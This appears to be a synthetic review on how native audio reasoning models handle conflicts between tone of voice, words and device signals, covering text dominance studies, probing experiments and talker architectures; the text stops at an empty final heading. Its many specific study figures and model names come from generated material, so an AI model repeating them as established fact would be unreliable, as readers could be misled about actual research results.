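# Conflicts between tone of voice, words and body in native audio reasoning models

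## Which signals a talking system sends, and when they conflict

A native audio model takes in speech and produces speech itself, without separate programs to transcribe the user and read the answer aloud. It therefore determines both the words and how they sound. Its tone can contradict its words, clash with the user's state, or conflict with what a robot's face or a device's lights show at the same moment. These conflicts range in seriousness from a bank's assistant turning down a loan in a cheerful voice to an assistant that stays soothing and unhurried while a caller describes chest pain.

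### From cascades to native audio models

Older voice assistants, and many current ones, are cascades of three programs. Speech recognition turns the user's speech into text, a text model writes a reply, and text-to-speech reads it aloud. Only text passes between the programs, so if the user is crying, the text model receives the words without the crying. The text-to-speech program has to pick a tone from the wording of the reply, or from any style instruction a developer has added. Mistral's *Voxtral 3*, a recent kit for building voice agents, follows this pattern, combining transcription with a speech synthesiser that Mistral advertises as emotionally adaptive.

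OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) argues against chaining models because every handoff adds delay and can lose timing, context or the rhythm of the conversation. OpenAI has a product to sell, but the point is hard to deny on the input side, since a plain transcript has no pitch or loudness. ElevenLabs, which has a large business in synthetic voices, has also moved away from chaining. Its customers used to need several models for a voice agent, but Eleven Realtime v1, announced on 20 October 2026, replaces them with one, according to Journal du Net's *ElevenLabs lance Eleven Realtime, des modèles speech-to-speech plus rapides et plus précis*.

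OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 in May as the company's first voice model with GPT-5-class reasoning. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* says the model handles audio input, reasoning and audio output in a single process, and lists its architecture as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore have to test the model to find out how much a user's tone affects its replies.

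Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, released in March 2026, processes continuous streams of audio, video or text and answers in speech, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). Wu and Ding (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, claim that it recognises pitch and pace better than the previous model and adjusts its response better when a user expresses frustration or confusion, but they give no figures for either claim. Google also offers an "affective dialog" setting for its native audio models. It is off by default, and the Gemini 3.1 models do not support it, according to LiveKit's partner documentation, *Gemini Live API*. In September 2026 Google added two newer models, which Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*, call its most advanced for live dialogue.

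The Chinese company StepFun has published more about how its models work internally than either of these firms. Its Step-Audio-R1 appeared in November 2025. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor in April, and StepFun (2026) followed in May with StepAudio 2.5 Realtime, an end-to-end speech model whose personality, catchphrases and emotional reactions customers can choose.

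### What reasoning adds

An audio reasoning model is a native audio model that works through intermediate steps before or while it speaks. Step-Audio-R1 has the simplest design, which *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. An encoder converts incoming sound into 25 sets of numerical features a second, and an adaptor halves that rate. A language model then takes in the features and writes out its reasoning, followed by its reply. The base version produces only text. Tian and colleagues adapted it for spoken conversation in a Realtime version, which reasons both while listening and while speaking, and produces its first sound after 0.92 seconds.

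GPT-Realtime-2 lets developers choose among five levels of reasoning, with "low" as the default, and can say a phrase such as "let me check that" while the user waits. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Live And Extended Thinking* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking also keeps the conversation going while it works on a complicated task.

GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI opened to developers in September 2026, splits its work between models. The voice model decides many times a second whether to talk, listen, wait or interrupt, and passes deeper work to a separate model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *One model talks another one thinks*. In OpenAI's sample code, the back-end model returns a reply of two short sentences, and the application forwards it to the voice model in a message that has a field for the content but none for the delivery. So if the answer is no, the model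 that worked out why does not choose the tone for saying it. The voice model may still choose well, because it receives the user's audio. Some native audio models have a similar internal split, called the thinker-talker design, in which one part plans the text and another turns it into sound.

More reasoning produces more correct answers. On Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, GPT-Realtime-2 scores 71.8% at its minimal setting and 96.6% at high. More reasoning usually also delays the response, sometimes considerably. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, the top scorer, StepAudio 3 Realtime, reaches 99.7% but takes 8.83 seconds to make its first sound. Big Bench Audio does not measure tone, so a model could answer every question correctly in an unsuitable one. The leaderboard also ranks systems on turn-taking, customer-service tasks,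 speed, price and user votes between pairs of systems. Only the votes could reflect an unsuitable tone, and they also reflect everything else users like or dislike.

In principle, reasoning should help with tone too, because a model that notes "the caller's voice is shaking" before it answers can use that to answer gently. This works only if the model reasons about the sound. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes a division of test questions into those that need the audio and those that a model can answer without it. Tian and colleagues found that earlier audio models tended to treat every question as if it didn't need the audio. Asked why a song is melancholy, such a model would cite sad lyrics rather than a minor key and a falling melody.

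### Tone of voice, valence and arousal

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, speed, rhythm and pauses of speech. Tone of voice is the attitude or emotion that listeners hear in prosody and voice quality (whether a voice is breathy, creaky or tense, for instance), apart from the words. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the voice company Hume AI, uses the example "I'm fine". Those two words can reassure, or they can express irritation, resignation, sarcasm or distress, depending on timing, loudness, stress, intonation, vocal effort and voice quality, but the transcript is the same in every case.

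Researchers often compare tones on two scales: valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal, which is how activated it is. Delight is high on both, grief is low on both, and panic is low in valence but high in arousal. When Ayllon and colleagues test transcription software, they group emotional speech into positive valence, negative valence with low arousal, and negative valence with high arousal. The scales are coarse, since rage and terror are close together on them but need different replies, and sarcasm has no obvious place at all. They are still precise enough to locate most of the trouble in the example that follows.

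### One refusal and three conflicts

Imagine a bedside painkiller dispenser with a voice, a small screen and a status light. At three in the morning its user, in pain and close to tears, asks for another tablet. She has reached the limit for the night, so the device refuses: "I can't give you another one until six. I can call the night nurse for you now." The voice is bright and quick. The screen shows a large tick and the light turns green, because the software runs the same "request handled" routine after every request, whether granted or refused.

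| Signal | What it conveys | In this exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tone | The state she is in | Pain and distress: low valence, high arousal |
| The device's words | The decision, and what she can do next | No tablet before six, and the offer of a nurse |
| The device's tone | An attitude to the news and to the person who hears it | Pleased and brisk: high valence |
| The screen | The outcome of the request, in a form that stays visible | A tick, as if the device had granted it |
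| The status light | The state of the device, at a glance and from across the room | Green, as if all were well |

A voice-word conflict occurs when a reply's tone of voice expresses an attitude that its words contradict. For example, a system might refuse a listener a tablet in a voice that sounds like good news. A tired listener who catches half the sentence may reach for a tablet that is not there, and one who catches all of it may feel mocked.

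The bright tone is also wrong for a person in pain, whatever the words. A reply has a voice-situation conflict when its tone does not suit the user's state or the seriousness of the situation, even if the voice and words agree. Suppose the device instead speaks in a soft, leisurely murmur, which works well enough for a gentle refusal at night. The user then mentions that she has already taken eight tablets. If the device says "Please don't take any more, I'm calling for help" in the same murmur, the words and voice are both kind, but the tone is still wrong because it doesn't convey urgency. A good ambulance dispatcher would sound calm but not leisurely. The valence of the device's tone is acceptable, but the arousal is too low. Someone who checked the reply without the preceding conversation would probably pass it.

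A voice-body conflict occurs when the tone of voice contradicts the face, gesture, posture, lights or screen of the robot or device. The original reply, a cheerful refusal, has no such conflict, because the bright voice, the tick and the green light all suggest success. Only the words contradict them. Suppose a developer then retrains the voice to sound sober and gentle but leaves the lighting routine unchanged. The tone now matches the words but contradicts the tick and the green light. Fixing one conflict has created another, which is a reason to check all the signals together even when the complaint is about one.

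Finding a conflict does not show which signal is wrong. If the device had said "No can do, champ!" in a grave and gentle voice, the voice and words would also conflict, but the voice would be worth keeping.

These conflicts have no settled collective name. "Cross-modal dissonance" is sometimes used, but it is not an established term, and like "cognitive dissonance" it suggests a feeling, here in the listener, rather than a property of the output. "Incongruence" is the broadest term researchers use. Others write of "acoustic-semantic conflict" when the sound and meaning of speech disagree, or "semantic-acoustic alignment" when they agree. Both of these terms apply only to speech, so they don't cover other signals, such as a green light.

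### Conflict and deliberate contrast

Some mismatches between tone and words are deliberate and convey the speaker's meaning. When someone says "lovely weather" in a flat drawl during heavy rain, the listener can tell from the drawl that the speaker means the opposite. Ayllon and colleagues include sarcasm among the things that an expressive text-to-speech system should be able to render. A model that always matched its tone to the literal meaning would fail at it. StepFun markets the companion character that launched with StepAudio 2.5 Realtime as witty and opinionated, and such a character will sometimes deliberately use a tone that conflicts with its words.

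Sarcasm differs from the cheerful refusal because its contrast serves a purpose and the listener can recognize it. GPT-Live-1 lets developers set tone, pace and style in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. An instruction to sound upbeat applies to every response, including refusals, unless somebody writes an exception. The developer intended the upbeat voice, but that is not enough, because the user at three in the morning can only hear it as callous. The same problem arises when a character teases someone who turns out to be in trouble.

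The more common and more important case of legitimate contrast is between the system's tone and the user's. A caller shouts about a lost parcel and the agent answers quietly. Their tones differ widely in valence and arousal, but most people would say that the agent is doing its job, and experiments on listeners' preference for calm replies support that view. In Ayllon and colleagues' problem redirection test, a system does well by staying composed with a hostile user and steering back to the underlying problem. In another of their tests, the user's words confirm an action while the voice sounds hesitant or afraid, and a reply that sounded equally frightened would not help. OpenAI promises that GPT-Realtime-2 will sound calm while it resolves an issue and empathetic when the user is frustrated, rather than copying the user's mood.

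Measuring a voice-situation conflict therefore means comparing the system's tone with the tone the reply calls for, given its words, the user's state and what the reply is meant to achieve. The simplest measure, the distance between the user's speech and the system's reply on the two scales, would penalise the quiet agent and give a perfect score to one that shouted back. It would also score the bedside device highest when it sounded close to tears. No formula in common use gives the right tone, and Ayllon and colleagues leave that judgement to human listeners in their spoken-conversation tests.

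## How the user's tone gets lost before the reply is planned

A system can adapt its tone to the user only if the user's state influences the reply it plans. A native audio model, unlike a cascade, receives the sound of the user's voice before it plans, but it can still plan from the words alone. Its tone will then suit a calm person who said the same words. Following the words when they conflict with the tone of voice is called text dominance. It can happen because the model doesn't detect the tone, or because it detects the tone but doesn't use it to plan the reply.

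### Crying callers and frightened customers

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial systems on simulated phone calls in which the caller's words and voice pointed to opposite decisions (*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*). In one scenario, the system plays an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call, and the caller cries while insisting that everything is fine. The dispatcher should send someone to check. In another, it plays a bank officer, and a customer confirms a transfer of $8,400 in a frightened voice. Somebody may be forcing her, so the officer should escalate. In the last, it plays a food drive recruiter, and a caller agrees to help in a mocking voice. The recruiter should not sign him up.

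Each call opened with a synthetic clip that had two versions, with the same words but different delivery. A language model then wrote the caller's further lines without naming the emotion, and the speech synthesiser spoke them in the same manner as the opening. Five human listeners who checked the opening clips reported the crying, fear or sarcasm in all 15 judgments of the emotional versions and in only 4 of 15 judgments of the neutral ones.

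The table shows how many of five calls each system decided according to the caller's words. The last column shows how many transfers requested in a frightened voice each system escalated after the researchers added an instruction not to approve on words alone if the voice suggested pressure.

| System | Ended the call with the crying caller | Approved the frightened transfer | Enrolled the sarcastic volunteer | Escalated the frightened transfer under the added instruction |
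|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Without the added instruction, the systems ended every callback and approved every transfer when the caller sounded calm, and enrolled every volunteer who sounded sincere. An emotional voice changed the outcome only once, when GPT-Realtime-2 did not approve a frightened caller's transfer. None of the systems remarked on the sarcasm, although the recruiter's standing instructions already told it to listen for whether callers who agreed were willing. Someone reviewing only the transcripts would find nothing wrong with these calls.

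Three of the four systems can detect crying. Bartelds and colleagues played each opening clip 20 times and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus answered yes every time for the emotional versions and never for the neutral ones. GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live also detected the emotions reliably. A text model that saw only the transcripts never answered yes for distress or fear and did so in 5 of 20 runs for sarcasm, so the wording alone did not reveal the emotions.

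Unlike the other systems, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash labeled both the frightened and the calm customer as frightened, in all 20 runs for each. It also labeled the sincere volunteer as sarcastic far more often than the sarcastic one. Yet its decisions on the phone matched those of the other systems.

Direct questions do not always recover what is in the voice, though. When older-sounding voices read lines written for a preschool child, GPT-Realtime-2 gave no adult age in 40 runs, even though it had been instructed to go by the voice if the two conflicted. When an Australian speaker read a passage about Italy, the model identified the accent as Italian and cited acoustic cues that were not in the recording. An audio reasoning model could similarly invent an observation about the caller's voice in its intermediate steps, so such an observation is weak evidence that the model used the sound at all.

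Prompting helped in some cases. When mildly instructed to pay close attention to how the caller sounds, GPT-Realtime-2 escalated three of five transfers when the caller sounded frightened, but also three of five when the caller sounded calm. It escalated more often without getting better at telling the two apart. The stronger instruction shown in the table worked better. With it, the four systems together escalated 15 of 20 transfers from frightened callers, and each still approved four of five from calm callers.

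Under the stronger instruction, the systems kept the line open for the crying caller in only 1 of 20 calls. They mentioned the caller's distress more often but still ended the call. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash Live turned away the sarcastic volunteer, in one of five calls under each instruction. The standing instructions may explain some of this unevenness. The dispatcher's prompt describes a "short, routine callback", which encourages ending the call quickly, whereas a bank officer has an obvious alternative to approving a transfer.

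Five calls per condition is a small number, but the results are so lopsided that more calls of the same kind would be unlikely to change the conclusion. Other voices, other prompts or real callers might change it. The study also scores decisions, not the sound of the replies, so a voice-situation conflict can only be inferred. The inference is small, because a system that has treated a crying caller's emergency as a routine call is unlikely to sound concerned.

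### Measuring text dominance

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, introduced a simple measure, the text dominance ratio:

text dominance ratio = replies that follow the text ÷ (replies that follow the text + replies that follow the audio)

A ratio of 0 means that the model always followed the audio, and 1 means that it always followed the text. The ratio excludes invalid replies. Under the original prompts, Bartelds and colleagues' systems handled 60 calls from crying, frightened or sarcastic callers and followed the words in 59. If the one unapproved transfer counts as following the voice, the ratio is 59 ÷ (59 + 1), or 0.98. With the stronger instruction, the ratio falls to at most 0.25 for the frightened callers' transfers but is still 0.95 for the crying caller.

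Billa devised the ratio for conflicts between the words in a recording and the words in a transcript, which don't involve tone. For example, a model might be given a recording that mentions three cats and a transcript that mentions five, with a warning that the transcript may be wrong and an instruction to answer from the audio. Across 57,602 such items in eight languages, three models that are now old had ratios of 0.17 (Gemini 2.0 Flash), 0.23 (GPT-4o) and 0.63 (Qwen2-Audio, a small open model).

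The more lasting result comes from a control in which Billa replaced the recording with its transcript, so the model had to choose between two written versions. Gemini's ratio fell to 0.016 and GPT-4o's to 0.009. Both models could weigh conflicting sources well enough when both were text, and Gemini answered 97% of questions correctly from the recording alone. The models gave the same information less weight when it arrived as sound. Text dominance therefore can't be explained only by emotions being subtle or hard to name, because it also occurs with spoken numbers, which are neither.

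A model would score 1 if it could not detect crying at all, but also if it detected crying perfectly and ignored it, so a high ratio does not show why the model followed the text. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the model's behavior with and without the sound.

### What the sound adds

Ayllon and colleagues, who all work for the voice company Hume AI, made this comparison with 15 speech-to-speech systems. Each system answered the same scenarios once from audio and once from a transcript, and human raters scored the replies on a five-point scale. If the systems used the user's tone, they should have done better with the audio. On nine naturalistic scenarios, four systems did better with the audio, ten did worse and one scored the same. On ten scripted scenarios, ten did better and five did worse. Nine of the 15 systems did better with audio on one set of scenarios and worse on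 the other.

Both splits are close to what chance would produce, and Ayllon and colleagues present the results as descriptive only. GPT-Realtime-2 showed a small gain of 0.17 points from the audio, consistent across both sets. The three Gemini systems showed a difference close to zero on both sets. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, still had the highest score of any system, 3.76, for responding to users whose tone qualified or contradicted their words, and it seems to have done this largely without using the tone.

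Another test in the set measured whether the agent responded appropriately to emotionally ambiguous speech. A GPT-4o-based pipeline from the company Inworld scored highest, at 3.36, followed by GPT-Realtime-2 at 3.34. The 0.02 gap is too small to mean anything by itself, but a native audio model that made full use of the user's voice should have beaten a modular pipeline by a wide margin.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a more tightly controlled test. Their benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion, in four conditions:

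- neutral words spoken with varying emotion;
- words and voice that express the same emotion;
- words and voice that conflict, as in sarcasm;
- sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs.

In the three conditions with words, the models answered from the transcript, from the audio, or from both together.

Accuracy on such questions can mislead, because a model that nearly always answers "neutral" will score well wherever neutral is the right answer. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the score each model would get if it ignored the input but still chose each emotion just as often. If a model chooses emotion *i* in a share *p*ᵢ of its answers, and that emotion is correct for a share *q*ᵢ of the questions, the expected score is the sum of *p*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ over all emotions. Given only the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% on neutral sentences, where neutral was always the right answer,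 and its expected score was also 96.6%.

When the same model had to name the emotion from the audio of neutral sentences, it scored 34.9% against a baseline of 12.8%. That is poor but well above guessing, so it is a little harsh to say that the model only transcribes. Adding the transcript hurt some other models. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.0% from the audio alone but only 19.8% from the audio and transcript together. The transcript added no information about the speaker's emotion, yet it displaced much of what the model had picked up from the sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead improved to 41.7% when it received both.

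When words and voice conflicted, the best score was 42.6%, barely above the 39.0% from always choosing the most common emotion. On laughs and sighs, the same strategy would have scored 32.6%, but no model scored above 22.7%, so the models did not use the sound even when there were no words.

### Frustration that only people notice

The LISTEN models date from 2025, and several newer models recognise a strongly emotional voice quite well. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026), seven of eight models labelled acted anger as frustrated in 73 to 100% of clips and never labelled neutral speech that way. The eighth, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, labelled only 21% of the angry clips as frustrated. But users who are annoyed with an assistant seldom sound as angry as these actors, and the main experiment used milder speech.

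Luo and colleagues made four spoken versions of each of 353 questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics and instruction following. The versions covered every combination of neutral or impatient wording with a neutral or impatient voice, while the task, the correct answer and the speaker stayed the same. Each model answered the question. In a separate call, it heard the same clip with an instruction to ignore the content and label the voice as neutral or frustrated.

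When the wording was neutral, the models labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips. Ten people listened to 15-second excerpts and labelled 56% of the frustrated ones and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated, so they were right 65.3% of the time. On the same excerpts, the eight models were right 48 to 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The listeners therefore heard some frustration that the models did not report. It was faint even to them, and a standard emotion classifier called 82% of the frustrated clips neutral.

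Impatient wording had a much larger effect, leading the models to label a neutral voice as frustrated in 40 to 75% of clips, although they were explicitly told to ignore the words. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) had found the same with four older models and a similar instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, those models' answers had an association of 0.65 with the emotion of the words and 0.08 with the emotion of the voice.

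When a frustrated voice came with impatient words, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two other models were more likely to report frustration as the voice became more activated. So the voice contributed least when it was the only clue to the user's mood.

The frustrated voice left accuracy statistically unchanged in seven of the eight models. Luo and colleagues argue that accuracy alone cannot show that these models are robust to frustrated users, because a model cannot be robust to frustration it does not perceive. They reserve "genuine robustness" for models that perceive the frustration and still answer equally well. By that standard, the models are robust to impatient wording, but their stable accuracy is not evidence that they are robust to an impatient voice. The eighth model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, gained 7.7 percentage points from the frustrated voice, although it labelled that voice as frustrated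 in only 1.7% of clips.

Impatient wording also left the style of the replies unchanged in every model. This consistency is desirable for exam questions, where an annoyed user should get the same answer as anyone else, but it is less reassuring for tone of voice, because the models had often recognised the frustration and still replied in the same manner. However, the instruction to answer exactly left little room for a change of manner in these tasks.

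The two "hear but do not listen" studies have nearly the same title but describe different failures. In Bartelds and colleagues' study, most systems could name the crying when asked but failed to act on it. The models in Luo and colleagues' study could not name mild frustration even when asked, although there is evidence that the sound had left a trace inside two of them.

### Where the tone fades inside the network

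That evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity, layer by layer, to test whether it contains a piece of information. Luo and colleagues probed the two open models in their study, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio. In the middle of the audio encoder, a probe could tell the frustrated version of a clip from the neutral one 67% of the time for Qwen2.5-Omni and 69% for MiMo-Audio, where chance is 50%. At the point where the model produces its answer, accuracy had fallen to 61% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 54% for MiMo-Audio, and the latter was statistically no better than chance.

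Speaking styles that are more distinct are preserved better. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including whispered, laughing, happy and sad. They compared how well a probe could identify the style at different stages with how often the model described it correctly. With seven styles, random guessing would be correct 14% of the time.

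| Model | Probe, best layer of the audio encoder | Probe, end of the language model | Model's own description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | about 82% | 78–80% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | about 84% | about 74% | 54% |
| Chroma | about 85% | about 60% | 23% |

In Qwen2-Audio, the style is still present at the end, but the model hardly uses it. Comparing the probe with the model's descriptions is a little unfair, because the probe learns to choose among seven labels while the model describes the tone freely. However, the answers also follow the words. Chroma, for example, described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including the laughing one.

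Qwen2.5-Omni, a partial counterexample, correctly identified 94% of whispers and 85% of laughing speech. It has nearly the same encoder and language model as Qwen2-Audio, but its developers also trained it to produce speech. Koduru and colleagues credit this training with preserving information about speaking style. They may be right, but one pair of models is weak evidence. Even with this training, Qwen2.5-Omni did worse in LISTEN when it received a transcript, and it entirely missed the subtler cue of a frustrated voice in Luo and colleagues' study when the words were neutral.

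Probes can show that a model has information about the speaker's voice, but they can't explain why the text overrides it. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by intervening in Qwen2-Audio. They gave the model a recording with a written claim about it, for instance that a happy speaker was angry, and warned it that the two might not match. Text dominance averaged 0.78 across six models. Inside Qwen2-Audio, a probe could identify the speaker's gender perfectly at the point where the sound enters the language model, but the text contributed an estimated 18 times or so as much as the sound to the model's decisions.

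Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the audio signal inside the network by five, but text dominance stayed the same and the model's accuracy on a basic ability check fell from 100% to 10%. They also tried a published fix that copies activity from later layers back into earlier ones. It had no effect, but it also failed on the task it was designed for, so the result is uninformative.

They then tried to weaken the text's influence by blocking chosen attention connections, through which each position in a language model's sequence draws on earlier ones. Cutting the link between the written claim and the final answer changed nothing, because the model had already copied the claim into the question and the answer options, where the final answer could still draw on it.

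The successful intervention stopped every newly generated word from drawing on the claim in the middle layers (10 to 21 of 32) while the model described the speaker freely. The share of descriptions that repeated the false claim fell from 100% to 38% for emotion and from 100% to 43% for gender. Accuracy rose on items where the claim and voice agreed, so the block had not simply damaged the model. The same block in the late layers had no effect. In this model, the text overrides the voice midway through the language model, through the intervening words, well after the audio has entered the model.

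The samples in this last experiment were small, and the true figure for emotion could be anywhere from 21% to 57%. The evidence for the mechanism comes from a single older model. More importantly, a written claim about a speaker differs from the speaker's own words. When a caller says everything is fine while crying, both signals are in one recording, and nobody has yet shown that the words override the tone through the same mechanism.

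### What each failure would take to repair

A model that fails to perceive the tone needs better information. A separate emotion recogniser could supply it as text, such as a note that the caller sounds frightened. Corrêa and colleagues' recogniser, trained only on the sound, identified the emotion in about half of their synthetic clips. The four language models mostly scored between 25 and 40%, where guessing would give 25%. Models favour text, so such a note would influence the reply.

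The recogniser's label would also influence the model when it was wrong. Qwen2-Audio followed false written claims about a speaker's emotion in 99% of Banerjee and colleagues' conflict items, despite the warning. A recogniser that is wrong half the time could therefore mislead the model about a voice it might otherwise have judged correctly. A recogniser like the one that labelled most of Luo and colleagues' clips neutral would only reinforce the model's tendency to overlook mild frustration.

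Better tone perception does little for a model that already perceives the tone but fails to act on it. The bank scenario suggests that an instruction can help if it names the decision and specifies what the tone should change. Billa's experiments suggest that giving the model a reason to distrust the text also helps. Describing the transcript as deliberately corrupted cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's text dominance ratio from 0.19 to 0.04, while a plain order to ignore the transcript cut it to 0.08. However, most people who say they are fine mean it, so a voice agent can hardly treat every user's words as corrupted.

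One of Billa's prompts asked the model to write down what it heard before answering, but this backfired and raised the ratio to 0.33. In audio reasoning models, an intermediate step that begins by restating the user's words could likewise strengthen the tendency that reasoning should correct. Nobody has tested this for tone of voice, but the possibility is a reason to check what the intermediate steps contain before relying on them.

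Where instructions fail, as they did with the crying caller, the model has to be trained to respond to tone, for instance on pairs of recordings that differ only in tone and call for different replies. Billa's results suggest that this training should adjust the language model itself, which reduced text dominance. Adjusting only the component that feeds sound into the language model made text dominance worse. The training would also have to reward a change in the reply and not just a correct label, since a model can recognise frustration in a user's words and still answer in the same style.

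## How planned words become a tone of voice, and how often the two disagree

A model that detects a user's distress and plans a suitable reply can still speak it in the wrong tone. Most models plan in text, so the pitch, pace and loudness have to come from another source, which depends on the model's design.

### From hidden state to sound

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that reflects the conversation so far, and revises it layer by layer. The state at the last layer determines the next text token. In the thinker-talker design, this language model is called the thinker. A second, usually smaller network called the talker uses the thinker's hidden states to predict speech tokens, which a decoder turns into a waveform.

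*MiniMind-O Technical Report* (Gong, 2026) describes a thinker-talker model small enough to follow in detail, with eight layers in the thinker and four in the talker. The talker combines a hidden state from the middle of the thinker with its own earlier speech tokens. It then predicts eight parallel streams of speech tokens, which the decoder turns into sound.

The tone can come from several places along this route. The hidden state reflects the meaning of the reply and of the conversation before it, and may also reflect how the user sounded. Each new speech token also has to continue the sound of the talker's earlier ones, so a reply that starts brightly will tend to stay bright. MiniMind-O also takes a short sample of the desired voice. If the sample sounds cheerful, some of that cheerfulness could carry over to every reply, though Gong measured only how closely the output resembled the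 speaker.

The talker, the part of the model that produces speech tokens, can also receive the user's audio directly, along with the planned reply. In *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a model called SASLM that works this way. An audio judge rated its replies 4.31 out of 5 with the direct connection and 4.21 without it. The gain is small, but the connection would let a user's crying soften the voice even if the planned words didn't reflect it, and might also let a user's shouting make the voice louder.

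### Interleaved text and speech, and speech without text

In some native audio models, a single network produces both the words and the speech, with no separate talker. Its vocabulary includes text tokens and speech tokens, and it alternates between them, writing a little text, then the speech for it, then more text. *MOSS-Speech* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes GLM-4-Voice, an open model, as working in chunks like this. Each speech token can depend on all the text and sound before it, so the network can adjust the tone as the reply develops, but not to suit words it hasn't written yet.

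MOSS-Speech answers in speech without writing any text first. Zhao and colleagues argue that an intermediate text limits expression, because laughter and hesitation have no natural written form. Speech and text tokens share the first 32 of the model's 36 layers, then split into separate four-layer branches. The team chose this split after comparing the hidden states for spoken sentences and their transcripts in a 28-layer model. The states became more similar over the first 11 layers and less similar again in the last three.

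When a model has no text plan, its speech tokens determine the words and as much of the tone as they can hold. MOSS-Speech uses 12.5 tokens per second of speech, at 14 bits each. Zhao and colleagues trained the encoder that defines these tokens only on speech recognition. The same words have the same transcript whether they are sobbed or laughed, so this training does little to make the tokens record the difference. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much tone the tokens preserve. The tokens in MiniMind-O carry about six times as many bits per second, which leaves more room for tone. The decoder has to fill in whatever the tokens leave out, without access to the conversation.

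Text also influences a model like this through its training data. Zhao and colleagues built more than 1.5 million spoken question-and-answer pairs from written ones. GPT-5 adapted the answers for speech and suggested emotional tones, and text-to-speech programs produced the recordings. MOSS-Speech therefore learned its manner of speaking largely from synthetic speech whose emotional tone a text model had suggested. The team discarded recordings in which 20% or more of the words came out wrong, but it describes no similar check for tone.

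The evaluation of MOSS-Speech covers only correct answers and sound quality, so it can't show whether speech without text has fewer conflicts between voice and words. It does show lower accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, where MOSS-Speech answered 28.8% correctly in speech and GLM-4-Voice with text guidance answered 43.2%. On two other sets of questions, MOSS-Speech was at most two percentage points behind.

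### Why states that predict text are poor guides to prosody

Wang and colleagues describe a gap between what a speech model understands and how it sounds. They trace it to the model's hidden states, which are learned mainly by predicting text. A gentle and a cheerful delivery of the same sentence contain the same words, so predicting text doesn't teach the model to distinguish them. If the talker relies on these states, it can produce the right words in a flat or unsuitable tone.

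Wang and colleagues used linear probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, to find out how easily emotion could be read from different stages of SASLM:

- **Token embeddings**, which represent each piece of text without its context, gave an accuracy of 18.1%, which the team calls near-random.
- **Hidden states**, which include context, gave 41.4%.
- **The output of an added layer**, which compresses the hidden states and passes on what helps to produce expressive speech, gave 64.5%.

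The rise from 18.1% to 41.4% shows that context helps. "Six" has no emotion by itself, but "not until six" may be bad news for someone in pain. The further rise to 64.5% comes from the added layer, which computes its output from the hidden states alone and so can't add information they lack. The hidden states must therefore have contained more about emotion than the 41.4% suggests, in a form that a linear classifier couldn't fully read.

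The probes don't show what the talker uses, though. A talker is much more powerful than a linear classifier and might extract information the probes missed. A more direct test is to give the hidden states to the talker and listen to the result.

Wang and colleagues also compared different inputs to the talker. When it received only the token embeddings, the audio judge's overall rating was 4.17 and the word error rate was 3.61%. Adding the hidden states directly raised the overall rating only to 4.20 and more than doubled the word error rate, to 8.29%. The rating for emotion fell slightly, from 4.06 to 4.04. The unprocessed states thus disturbed the pronunciation and contributed almost nothing to the expression. When the hidden states first passed through the compressing layer, the overall rating reached 4.31 and the word error rate was 4.74%.

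Gong, who worked on pronunciation, also considers the thinker's last layer a noisy guide for speech, because it is so specialised in choosing the next text token. The talker made more errors when it took its states from too deep in the thinker. Very early layers also work poorly because they contain too little context to determine, for example, whether a common Chinese character is pronounced *de* or *di* in a given sentence. Gong's results and the split that Zhao and colleagues saw in the last layers of their model suggest that the problem is not limited to SASLM, but only Wang and colleagues tested it on emotion.

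### Speaking before the answer is known

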